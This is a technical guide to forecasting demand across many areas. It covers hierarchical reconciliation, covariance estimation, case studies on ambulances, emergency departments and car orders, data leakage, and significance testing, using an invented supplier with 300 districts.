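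With few areas, a forecast of the total improves the area forecasts much less. Nguyen and colleagues simulated two areas that respond to one hidden factor and used separate models with the correct coefficients. Reconciliation reduced the sum of the mean squared errors for the two areas and the total only from 8.60 to 8.57. In a second simulation, the forecast for one area used next period's value of the factor, as a finance ministry's forecast might use its own payment schedule. Reconciliation then reduced the sum from 7.78 to 4.34, close to the minimum of 4. The gap between the forecast total and the sum of the area forecasts reflected this extra information, so reconciliation greatly improved the other forecasts.

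A forecast of the total doesn't help when the area models already contain everything it could add. Neubauer and Filzmoser proved a similar result for forecasts that must agree over time, such as quarterly and annual ones. If a simple autoregression correctly describes the quarterly series, minimum-trace reconciliation gives the annual forecast no weight and becomes bottom-up. A regional total is different because it includes other areas' records, which an area's independent model doesn't use. But in the basic version of the invented example, where all districts have the same persistence and unrelated surprises, the best forecast of the total is exactly the sum of the best district forecasts, so reconciliation has no gap to distribute.

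Minimum-trace reconciliation also uses other areas' information only through the gap. Nguyen and colleagues note that its proof assumes the base forecasts are unbiased given the past of every series. This assumption fails whenever one area's past helps to predict another. They regress each series on all the base forecasts, with a penalty on large coefficients, and show that the results still add up. On monthly tourism data for 77 Australian regions, the best of several versions reduced the squared error by more than 10 per cent on average across all levels. At the national level, it reduced the error by about 5 per cent over the first six months, while the usual reconciliation methods hardly helped. A planner who had to choose a version in advance might gain less.

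### Choosing and estimating the error covariances

The planner doesn't know W, but some simple choices avoid estimating most of it. *Ordinary least squares* treats all errors as uncorrelated and equally large. *Structural scaling* makes each variance proportional to the number of areas in the series. *Variance scaling* uses each series' estimated error variance but sets correlations to zero, so W is diagonal. The table shows their results for the wave of illness, where the correct choice would close the whole gap by adjusting the district forecasts and leave the national forecast unchanged.

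| Assumption about errors | Part of the gap that the districts absorb | Mean squared error for one district |
|---|---|---|
| Correct variances and correlations | 100% | 1.48 |
| Ordinary least squares | 99.7% | 1.48 |
| Structural scaling | 50% | 1.51 |
| Correct variances, covariances halved | 26% | 1.55 |
| Correct variances, no correlations | 1.4% | 1.60 |

Variance scaling, the last row, loses almost the whole gain because it ignores correlations between districts, although every variance in it is correct. The 300 district variances add up to 480, but the district errors rise and fall together, so their sum has a variance of about 43,500. The national forecast has an error variance of about 33,000, so it is more accurate than the summed district forecasts, but variance scaling treats the summed district forecasts as far more accurate.

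Ordinary least squares does well here only because the districts are the same size. It changes every area's forecast by the same number of packs, so closing a gap of 600 packs would take about 2 packs from a district's forecast whether it orders 500 packs or 1, and the smaller district's forecast would become negative. Other versions of minimum-trace reconciliation can also produce negative forecasts from non-negative ones. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2022) prevent this by adding a constraint.

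Estimating every covariance can mean estimating far more values than there are weeks of data. If the invented supplier also forecasts 30 regions, it has 331 series and must estimate 54,946 distinct entries in W from 104 weeks. *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (2026) warns that inverting the full estimate can become unstable as the number of series grows and errors become strongly correlated.

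Nguyen and colleagues show that minimum-trace reconciliation with an estimated W amounts to regressing each area's past errors on the past gaps, so the error added by estimating W is easy to calculate. With only a national total, there is one gap and each district has one coefficient. Estimating it from 104 weeks of data adds about 1 per cent to the squared error. With 30 regions as well, there are 31 gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed, estimating the coefficients adds about 43 per cent, which is several times the 7.5 per cent gain in the wave example.

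The usual compromise is to shrink the estimate towards a diagonal matrix:

W = λ × estimated variances only + (1 − λ) × full estimate

When λ is 1, this is variance scaling. Smaller values keep more of the estimated correlations. Shrinkage reduces estimation error but also weakens real correlations, and the table shows that halving them can lose more than half of the gain. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) instead shrinks the estimate towards a matrix in which all errors share one component. This suits areas affected by the same weather or epidemics, and needs only one variance for the shared component and one for each series.

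### Ambulance demand in Britain and Alberta

Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman (2024), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting in Emergency Medical Services*, tested reconciliation on daily incidents attended by a British ambulance service from October 2015 to July 2019. They divided the national total by control area (three), health board (seven), incident priority and incident type. Because these groupings cross, the total can't be split in a unique way, so they couldn't use top-down forecasts. The 1,530 series include 691 at the lowest level, such as urgent chest-pain cases in one health board.

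The service fixes its plans six weeks ahead, so the researchers scored forecasts for 43 to 84 days ahead, made from ten start dates. Their models were exponential smoothing, two Poisson regressions with calendar inputs, and a "stationary" forecast that assumes future days will resemble past ones. The ensemble averages all four. They reconciled the forecasts with the minimum-trace method. The table gives mean squared errors, divided by those of a forecast that repeats the figure from a week earlier.

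| Model | Forecasts | Total | Control areas | Health boards | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | base | 0.963 | 0.930 | 0.899 | 1.038 |
| Exponential smoothing | reconciled | 0.877 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 1.289 |
| Poisson regression | base | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.923 | 1.002 |
| Poisson regression | reconciled | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.902 | 2.493 |
| Ensemble | base | 0.782 | 0.856 | 0.876 | 1.008 |
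| Ensemble | reconciled | 0.753 | 0.844 | 0.872 | 2.260 |

Reconciliation improved the ensemble's forecasts by 4 per cent for the total, 1 per cent for control areas and less than half a per cent for health boards. At the lowest level, it more than doubled the squared error. Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman attribute this to noise in those series and possibly to very different patterns in the aggregates. The hierarchy also has 839 aggregate series, and the first training period was only about 940 days long, so W must have been very hard to estimate.

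The damage was probably concentrated in rare types of incident. Their counts are nearly always zero, so even a small adjustment is a large error relative to the usual variation. A score for the whole predicted distribution, measured in incidents instead of scaled units, barely changed at the lowest level, rising from 0.243 to 0.247 for the ensemble.

For a planner with 300 districts, the health boards are a closer comparison than the lowest level, which divides each board by type of incident and priority. The gain for the health boards was tiny. The researchers also tried bottom-up forecasts, ordinary least squares and variance scaling, but omitted the results because they found minimum trace more accurate. Minimum trace can't have been more accurate than bottom-up at the lowest level, because bottom-up leaves the base forecasts there unchanged, and those were more accurate than minimum trace.

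In their Alberta study, Rezaei and Ingólfsson forecast ambulance calls for smaller areas, each served by one station. They used five years of data to forecast two weeks ahead in eight-hour periods. Neither reconciliation nor joint forecasting improved these forecasts. Including a weekly pattern helped, but trends and other refinements did not. Simple exponential smoothing with a weekly pattern may therefore leave little error for a regional total to correct.

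### A hierarchical network for emergency departments

A neural network can learn from several levels at once instead of adjusting finished forecasts. Lino, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting*, built one for 81 Portuguese hospitals in five regions. It forecasts national visits for the next 28 days, then uses that forecast as an input for the regions, and each regional forecast as an input for that region's hospitals. Attention lets each hospital's forecast draw on the other hospitals' recent data. During training, a penalty discourages forecasts that don't add up, but small gaps can remain.

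The table compares it with other methods over 140 days starting in December 2023. The percentages are absolute errors relative to the number of visits. The last column gives the root mean squared error in visits per hospital per day.

| Method | Hospitals | Regions | Country | Hospitals, squared measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last 28 days | 15.4% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 31.6 |
| Separate ARIMA | 15.6% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 33.8 |
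| ARIMA, bottom-up | 15.6% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 33.8 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 16.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 35.9 |
| N-BEATS, a network without a hierarchy | 14.1% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 29.7 |
| Hierarchical network | 10.8% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 33.2 |

Top-down forecasting made the hospital forecasts less accurate, while bottom-up forecasting improved the regional and national ones. The hierarchical network had by far the lowest percentage errors for hospitals and regions. But its squared error for hospitals was higher than that from repeating the last 28 days, so it must have made more large errors. The comparison did not include minimum-trace reconciliation.

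Lino and colleagues varied only one of the hierarchical parts, the penalty for forecasts that don't add up. The average percentage error over the three levels was 7.13 without the penalty and 7.06 with the chosen one. Results varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs, so the penalty made no clear difference to accuracy. A much stronger penalty reduced the average gap between levels from 3.0 to 0.7 per cent but raised the hospital error to 11.9 per cent.

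The paper does not test the network without attention between hospitals, or without the higher-level forecasts as inputs. The network's advantage could therefore come from other features. For example, its inputs include the future days on which each department will be closed, while at least one of the competing networks used no inputs about future days.

### Car orders in 23 markets

*Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) studied monthly orders for a German premium car brand, from the brand total down to 4,386 series, each for one type of car in one market. Repeating the latest figure gave the lowest squared-error measure for the whole brand, while boosted trees trained on groups of series did best for individual types. A planner who uses the best model at each level therefore gets forecasts that don't add up to the forecast for the brand.

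The researchers then compared reconciliation methods over one six-month period. They rounded the bottom-up and minimum-trace forecasts to whole cars afterwards. The table shows absolute errors as percentages of orders.

| Model | Level | Base | Bottom-up | Minimum trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Brand | 26.9 | 56.2 | 39.6 |
| ARIMA | Markets | 30.4 | 71.2 | 39.3 |
| ARIMA | Types within markets | 61.6 | 57.9 | 72.1 |
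| Boosted trees | Brand | 18.5 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| Boosted trees | Markets | 35.0 | 35.9 | 35.2 |
| Boosted trees | Types within markets | 56.6 | 56.6 | 66.6 |

Minimum-trace reconciliation made the lowest-level forecasts worse for both models, and here it didn't improve the brand or market forecasts either. With exponential smoothing, it reduced the percentage error at the lowest level from 60% to 54%, but a scaled squared-error measure rose from 0.61 to 0.81. Much of this may be because W had to be estimated for almost 5,000 series from at most 11 years of monthly data.

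Rounding adds to the problem when demand is low. If a thousand series each have a forecast of 0.4 cars, rounding each forecast turns an expected total of 400 cars into zero. Nahrendorf and colleagues therefore chose whole-number forecasts that add up and stay as close as possible to the base forecasts, with more weight on the lowest level. For ARIMA, this reduced the error at the lowest level from 61.6 to 54.5 per cent but raised the error at the brand level from 26.9 to 31.7 per cent. For boosted trees, the error at the lowest level stayed at 56.6 per cent.

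### The uncertainty of the total

A planner who makes 300 area forecasts add up still needs to know how far the total could be wrong. When every area's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ,

variance of the total's error = 300 × σ² × (1 + 299 × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the bracket equals 30.9, so the standard deviation is about 5.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. This is true even if using the correlation doesn't improve any area's forecast.

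Suppose each district's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 packs. If the errors were independent, a central reserve of 285 packs would cover unexpected demand in 95 per cent of weeks. With a correlation of 0.1, that reserve would be enough in only about 62 per cent of weeks, and the supplier would need about 1,580 packs to cover 95 per cent. The districts would need about 4,900 packs in total if each kept its own reserve. Giacomini and Granger's work on aggregates implies that leaving spillovers out of the area models can make the total's errors even larger.

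A correlation of 0.1 is too small to detect reliably in any one pair of districts from 104 weeks of data. The planner can instead add up the districts' forecast errors for each week and measure how much the sum varies, which doesn't require estimating any pair's correlation. The 104 weekly sums give the standard deviation of the total's error to within about 7 per cent.

Simulation gives the whole range of outcomes. Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman generated 1,000 possible futures from each model by reusing past errors while preserving the correlations between series. Reconciling the ensemble's forecasts improved the score for the total's predicted distribution by 3 per cent. If the planner instead calculates the range from a normal distribution, the range's width depends on W, so a poor estimate of W distorts the reserve as well as the forecast. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for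 probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) addresses this by treating W as uncertain.

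## Testing the models and choosing one for each area

A joint model, meaning any model that uses other areas' data, usually differs from the independent model in several ways. It may share coefficients and use extra inputs, and the planner may have spent more time on it. To find out which difference improves the forecasts, the planner changes one thing at a time and tests every version from the same forecast origins.

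### A ladder of comparisons

| Step | Model | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent model | seasonal naive | whether the baseline is any good |
| 2 | Same inputs, shared or partially pooled coefficients | step 1 | the value of other areas' histories |
| 3 | Step 2 plus the regional average of last week's demand | step 2 | the value of other areas' latest figures |
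| 4 | Step 3 plus a spatial lag of the real neighbours | step 3 | what the neighbours add to the regional average |
| 5 | Step 4 with placebo neighbours | step 4 | whether it matters that the neighbours are near |
| 6 | The best of steps 2 to 4, reconciled | the same model unreconciled | the value of agreement with the totals |

Without step 3, a planner could mistake a common shock for a spillover. In the influenza forecasts for American states, for example, the national average helped about as much as the bordering states did. The regional average should leave out the area being forecast, because that area's own demand is already in the model.

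The gain at each step depends on the steps before it. Reconciliation and a regional average both bring in information about common shocks, so reconciliation may add little at step 6 even if it would have improved the independent forecasts from step 1. Reconciling those forecasts as well takes little extra work and shows whether the two methods overlap in this way.

*Placebo neighbours* are randomly chosen areas that replace an area's real neighbours in the model. Each area keeps the same number of neighbours and the same weights, and the planner re-estimates the coefficients. The placebos should not adjoin the area, but they should come from the same region, because otherwise the test may only detect that regions differ. A single random draw could give a misleading result by chance, so the planner repeats the comparison with, say, 99 draws. If proximity made no difference, the real neighbours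 would give better forecasts than all 99 sets of placebos only about 1% of the time.

### What placebo neighbours have revealed

In *How Much Graph Is Too Much?*, Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026) compared real and placebo neighbours in neural networks. Their baseline was a recurrent network that forecast each area from its own history, and they added a graph step to it with different sets of neighbours. The table gives total absolute error as a percentage of the total observed value, averaged over three training runs.

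| Neighbours | Unemployment, US states | Traffic speed, 207 sensors | Electricity demand, 52 US grid areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Real (borders, roads or grid links) | 1.36 | 7.64 | 5.27 |
| Random, same number per area | 1.27 | 7.81 | 5.31 |
| All real links rewired | 1.26 | 7.56 | 5.36 |
| Most similar in past changes | 1.23 | 6.87 | 5.00 |

For electricity demand, the real grid links reduced the error by 15 per cent and random links reduced it by 14 per cent. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the result is not good evidence for using the real links. The gain may come from national movements in demand, which any set of areas reflects, or from the extra layers that the graph step adds to the network. Testing a version that passes each area's own data through the same extra layers would separate these explanations.

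In the last row, each area's neighbours are the five areas whose changes were most correlated with its own, after subtracting the average change across all areas. These neighbours still gave clearly better forecasts than random ones for traffic and electricity, but barely better ones for unemployment, where one common movement accounts for 93 per cent of the variation.

A poor result at step 4 may also come from how the model uses the neighbours' data. The network in the table has a gate, a learned weight that controls how much those data affect each forecast. When Maru and colleagues removed the gate, the electricity error with the real links rose from 5.27 to 9.21 per cent, much higher than the error with no neighbours.

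Other placebo tests have had conflicting results. *Graph-Free Learning in Graph-Structured Data* (2023) put random or equal weights into several graph networks and found that carefully designed weights had little or no effect. In *Graph-Augmented LSTM for Forecasting Sparse Anomalies in Graph-Structured Time Series* (2025), however, random neighbours reduced a detection score for traffic anomalies from 0.85 to 0.77, about the same as a network with no graph. Congestion spreads along particular roads, so an unusual event at one sensor may be of little use in predicting traffic at a randomly chosen one. A planner therefore has to run the test on the organisation's own data.

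### Equal effort on every model

If the planner spends a month on the joint model and an hour on the separate ones, the comparison partly measures the planner's effort. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) found that better separate models removed much of the advantage of graph networks. On one traffic data set, a separate autoregression for each sensor had a mean absolute error of 21.6, against 14.6 for a well-known graph network. Adding the time of day to the autoregressions reduced their error to 17.1, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap.

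On weekly chickenpox cases in 20 areas, the graph network's squared error was 0.779, compared with 0.827 for separate models. Adding terms for the time of year lowered the separate models' error to 0.728, but the graph network didn't have those terms, so this second comparison is unfair to it. Martin and colleagues then used networks to correct the errors of the improved separate models, which gave 0.722 with a graph and 0.713 without one. The graph's apparent advantage on these data had come from the separate models' lack of time-of-year terms. On the traffic data, gaps of 15 to 35 per cent remained.

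Equal effort means giving every model the same calendar and local inputs, trying about the same number of settings for each, and refitting all of them on the same schedule, as Lyu and colleagues did in their epidemic benchmark. They also chose each method's settings using only the first training period and then kept them fixed.

### Data leaks that favour joint models

A *leak* occurs when a test gives a model information that it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews from 17 fields. The reviews had found errors affecting 329 papers, and every review reported leaks. The risk is especially high for joint models because they use many series, and a single figure from the forecast week in any one of them can reveal a shock shared across areas.

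In the earlier example of two invented districts, South's past demand doesn't help to forecast North's, because their surprises are correlated only within the same week. But if the planner misaligns the dates by one week, so that the test data include South's figure for the week being forecast, North's squared error falls by 36 per cent in the test. It doesn't fall in use, because South's figure for that week isn't available when the forecast is made.

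| Leak | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Figures not yet available | Monday's forecast uses a neighbour's figure that arrives on Wednesday | the gain shrinks when the planner delays each input by its real reporting lag |
| Revised figures | the test uses corrected sales, but the forecaster would have had the first report | the gain is concentrated in weeks with large revisions |
| Calculations on the whole record | averages, clusters or a weight matrix include the test weeks | the gain disappears when the planner recalculates them at every origin |
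| Training on other areas' test weeks | the planner holds out 100 districts but trains on the other 200 in the same weeks | the gain is largest in weeks with a common shock |
| Choosing on test results | the planner tries 40 versions and reports the best | the gain shrinks in later weeks |
| Test data in a pretrained model | the model's developers trained it on the same public series | the gain is missing on data recorded after the model's release |

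The first leak can go unnoticed in a widely used benchmark. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, examined four data sets on which models predict how, for example, a user's listening will be divided among music genres. In three of them, the test gave models each outcome right after its date stamp, about five days before the day it described. Removing the leak lowered the scores of all methods that used past outcomes by 3 to 17 per cent and changed the rankings, but methods that used only the raw activity records were essentially unaffected. In the fourth data set, models received a whole year's trade before predicting how that year's trade was divided, so simple counting gave a perfect score.

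Wang and colleagues recommend recording when a model has to predict each outcome and when that outcome becomes fully known. For a supplier, the second time should be when the figure reaches the planner. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) gives the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses totals for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who start at nine get a same-day forecast.

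Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, show how to detect the second leak. Aygün and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that an AI system's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions scored 11 per cent better than the combined forecast published by the American health authorities. The AI system's forecasts used the final figures, while the official ones had used the figures available at the time. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised. The two were equally accurate where it changed by 1 per cent or less, but the AI system was 31 per cent better where it changed by more than a quarter. A revised version of the system later led the rankings in real time, so the method was capable of good forecasts even though the leak had exaggerated its earlier accuracy.

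The planner can prevent this leak by saving a dated copy of the data every week. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps a similar archive of American economic statistics.

The third leak can make unrelated data appear to improve a forecast. Suppose a planner searches 299 unrelated districts and picks the one with the strongest correlation, which is typically about 0.3 by chance. If the planner estimates its coefficient from all 104 weeks and then tests on some of the same weeks, the squared error appears to fall by about 9 per cent. The fifth leak works the same way and also covers choices that people make by hand. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that choosing features, thresholds or regions by their test results also inflates the reported accuracy.

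Testing models on forecasts issued before the outcomes occur prevents nearly all these leaks, but *fev-bench* (2025) points out that this means waiting months for results.

### Choosing a score

Scaled errors, which are each district's errors divided by a typical error for that district, keep a few large districts from dominating the average. The planner should calculate the divisor from the training weeks only, so that the test weeks can't affect it.

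Scaling fails where a district sold nothing in the training weeks, because the divisor is then zero. The planner can measure errors in such districts in packs, without scaling, or combine the districts into larger groups. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) notes a similar problem with ratios to a naive forecast's individual errors, which are often undefined for products that rarely sell. Scaling also doesn't stop absolute error from tending to favour a forecast of zero. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the M5 competition, which had many slow-selling products, scored point forecasts by squared error for this reason.

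If the forecast sets a stock level, *quantile loss* is closer to what the organisation pays for:

quantile loss = q × shortage, or (1 − q) × surplus

where q is the share of weeks in which the stock should be enough. Suppose a missing pack costs 9 euros and a surplus pack costs 1 euro. The cheapest stock level is then the one that demand stays below 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, of the time. With 50 packs in stock, demand of 60 costs 90 euros and demand of 40 costs 10 euros, although the absolute error is the same. Quantile loss with q = 0.9 gives 9 and 1, so it ranks forecasts exactly as the cost does.

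Real costs are often less regular. A clinic pays for whole shifts, and a depot may order in boxes of 50, so a slightly better forecast may change no decision. The planner can run the test forecasts through the actual ordering or staffing rule and add up the costs. For stock, one simpler measure is the number of shortages. The models should forecast the quantity that the chosen score evaluates, because even an accurate forecast of average demand will do badly on a 90 per cent quantile loss.

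### The Diebold–Mariano test

For one district, the planner subtracts the joint model's loss from the independent model's loss in each week. Loss here means whatever the score measures, such as the scaled squared error. The *Diebold–Mariano test* then divides the average difference by its standard error:

test statistic = average loss difference / standard error

With many weeks of data, a value beyond about ±2 would occur only one time in twenty if the two models were equally accurate.

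For one-week forecasts, the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of weeks. Four-week forecasts from successive origins overlap, so one unexpected event affects several differences in a row. The usual correction, by Newey and West, adds the covariances between nearby weeks, giving less weight to weeks further apart. Without this weighting, the estimated variance can be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens often with standard versions of the test when records are short and forecasts reach several steps ahead.

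The test also assumes that loss differences are related only over short periods. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that the test loses power when they stay related for longer, particularly in comparisons with a naive forecast. A non-significant result may then mean only that the test missed a real difference.

The test is weak for a single district. If weekly loss differences have a standard deviation equal to 50 per cent of the independent model's mean squared error, their average over 26 test weeks has a standard error of 9.8 percentage points. To pass, the joint model would need a mean squared error about 20 per cent lower than the independent model's over those weeks.

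### Why 300 districts are not 300 pieces of evidence

Averaging over districts reduces the noise, but less than it seems to. A regional average improves the forecasts nearly everywhere in a week when a cold spell continues, but makes them worse nearly everywhere if the cold ends suddenly. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, found strong dependence of this kind in the loss differences between two organisations' growth forecasts for 29 countries.

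If every pair of n areas has a correlation of ρ between their loss differences, the average over all of them is as precise as an average over this many unrelated areas:

effective number of areas = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 300 districts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent districts is 300/30.9, or 9.7. With 3,000 districts it would be 9.97. Adding districts beyond 300 therefore hardly helps, but adding weeks does.

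*Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) gives a simple panel version of the test. The planner averages the loss differences over all areas in each week and applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting weekly series. The result is valid whatever the dependence between areas. In one of the paper's simulations, a test that treated areas as independent found a difference between equally accurate forecasts in 45 to 80 per cent of cases instead of the intended 5.

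Short records remain a problem even for tests that allow for dependence. In another simulation with 50 periods, one such test gave false positives in about 10 per cent of cases, while a test based on blocks of time stayed close to 5 per cent. For the block test, the planner could divide 26 weeks into five blocks, average the gain over all districts and weeks in each block, and apply an ordinary t-test to the five averages. If these were 13, −4, 8, −1 and 9 per cent, the mean gain would be 5 per cent with a standard error of 3.2. The t-statistic would be 1.6, well below the 2.8 needed for significance with five blocks. Lyu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole months, which keeps all areas' results for a month together.

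Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a model improves forecasts for cities by 8 per cent and worsens them by the same amount for rural districts, the overall test may find no difference. Both panel studies therefore include tests for groups that the planner defines in advance. These groups are also correlated with each other. When Qu and colleagues ignored this correlation, the false positive rate in one simulation was 50 to 80 per cent. Removing the correlation first brought the rate close to 5 per cent.

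### An invented results table

The invented supplier fits its models to the first 52 weeks of data, then forecasts each of the other 52 weeks one week ahead, refitting the models before each forecast. It uses weeks 53 to 78 to choose a model and weeks 79 to 104 to confirm the choice. The table gives invented results for weeks 53 to 78. Each district's squared error is divided by the independent model's squared error for that district, so that each district counts equally.

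| Model | Average squared error | Districts worse than with the independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.000 | – |
| Partially pooled coefficients | 0.990 | 122 |
| Plus regional average | 0.950 | 98 |
| Plus real neighbours | 0.946 | 94 |
| Placebo neighbours instead | 0.950 (range 0.948 to 0.952) | 98 |
| Regional average, reconciled | 0.949 | 97 |

The real neighbours beat all 99 placebo sets, so proximity probably matters, but it reduces the error by only 0.4 per cent. To achieve that reduction, the supplier would need a figure from every neighbouring district by Monday morning, whereas a regional average can still be calculated if a few reports are late. The planner therefore keeps the model with the regional average. It reduces the squared error by 5 per cent on average but increases it in 98 districts, almost a third of the total.

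If the loss differences were independent across the 300 districts, the standard error of that 5 per cent gain would be about 0.6 points, and the gain would be clearly different from zero. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the gain is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

### Choosing by district without chasing noise

The 26-week test is too short to justify keeping the independent model in all 98 districts where it did better, because many of those results are due to chance. The districts' measured gains from the joint model have a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Chance would produce a standard deviation of 9.3 even if every district had the same true gain. (This is slightly below the 9.8 for a single district because some of the chance variation moves all districts together.) The true gains therefore have a standard deviation of about √(11.1²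 − 9.3²), or 6 points. If they are normally distributed around 5 per cent, the joint model is truly worse in about 61 districts.

The remedy is to shrink each district's measured gain toward the average gain, as was done for the coefficients. The measured gain gets a weight of 6²/11.1², or 0.29, and the average gets 0.71. A district where the joint model looked 7 per cent worse has an estimated gain of 0.29 × (−7) + 0.71 × 5, or about +1.5 per cent, so it should still use the joint model. Only districts where the joint model looked at least 12 per cent worse, about 19 of them, should keep the independent model.

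Averaging the two models' forecasts avoids the choice. The squared error of an equal average is exactly

average of the two squared errors − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

so disagreement between the models makes the average more accurate than one would expect from their separate errors. In this example, the forecasts typically differ by a quarter of the independent model's typical error, which adds 1.6 points to half of the joint model's gain.

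The table shows what the planner could expect from each rule in new weeks, if the true average gain is 5 per cent.

| Rule | Average reduction in squared error | Districts improved | Districts made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model everywhere | 5.0% | 239 | 61 |
| Winner of the first 26 weeks in each district | 4.5% | 180 | 22 |
| Joint model unless the shrunken gain is negative | 5.1% | 232 | 49 |
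| Equal average everywhere | 4.1% | 274 | 26 |
| Perfect knowledge of the true gains | 5.7% | 239 | 0 |

Choosing the model that tested best in each district is less accurate on average than using the joint model everywhere, because many districts that would have gained from the joint model don't get it. Shrinkage corrects this but adds only 0.1 points to the average gain. Even knowing which model was truly better for each district would add only 0.7 points, so choosing by district isn't worth much effort here. It would be worth more with a longer test or larger real differences between districts.

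The winners' rule would remain unreliable even with a significance test in each district. If the models were equally accurate everywhere, 300 tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce about 15 significant results by chance. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) develops tests that account for such chance results when comparing large numbers of forecasters.

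### The decision and the monitoring rule

The equal average has a smaller expected gain than the joint model, but the evidence for its gain is much stronger. Its forecasts lie halfway between those of the two models, so its loss differences vary about half as much from week to week. Over 26 weeks, its gain is 4.1 per cent, with a standard error of 1.6 points, while the joint model's gain is 5 per cent, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The equal average also improves the forecasts in 274 districts, compared with 239 for the joint model. A supplier that cared only about the average gain could reasonably choose the joint model, or estimate a combination weight as Pesaran and colleagues do.

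The planner chooses the equal average and writes the rule down before looking at the confirmation period, weeks 79 to 104. In the invented data for those weeks, the average reduces squared error by 3.6 per cent. Over both periods the gain is 3.8 per cent, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the supplier adopts the average in all 300 districts. If the gain in the confirmation period had been close to zero, the planner should have kept the independent models and waited for more data. Trying other rules on the same weeks until one succeeded would have turned the confirmation period into a second selection period.

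The gain may not last. Bracher and Funk note that the relative performance of forecasting methods can fluctuate markedly over time. A new competitor or a change in reporting could also make the regional average misleading. The supplier therefore keeps recording the independent forecasts, which it needs for the average and can use alone if regional data arrive late.

Every 13 weeks, the planner calculates the average gain over all districts for the latest 26 weeks. If it is below zero, the supplier returns to the independent forecasts while the planner looks for the cause. If the true gain remains 3.8 per cent, each check has less than a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the equal average became 3 per cent less accurate than the independent models, the average gain over 26 such weeks would be below zero about 97 per cent of the time.

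A single district needs a stricter rule because its results are very noisy. It returns to its independent model only if the equal average looks at least 9 per cent worse over 26 weeks and is still worse over the next 26. The shrunken estimate falls below zero at the 9 per cent threshold. Two or three districts would normally meet this threshold at any one check. The planner should switch a district back sooner when there is a known local reason, such as a new hospital that makes its demand unlike that of its region.
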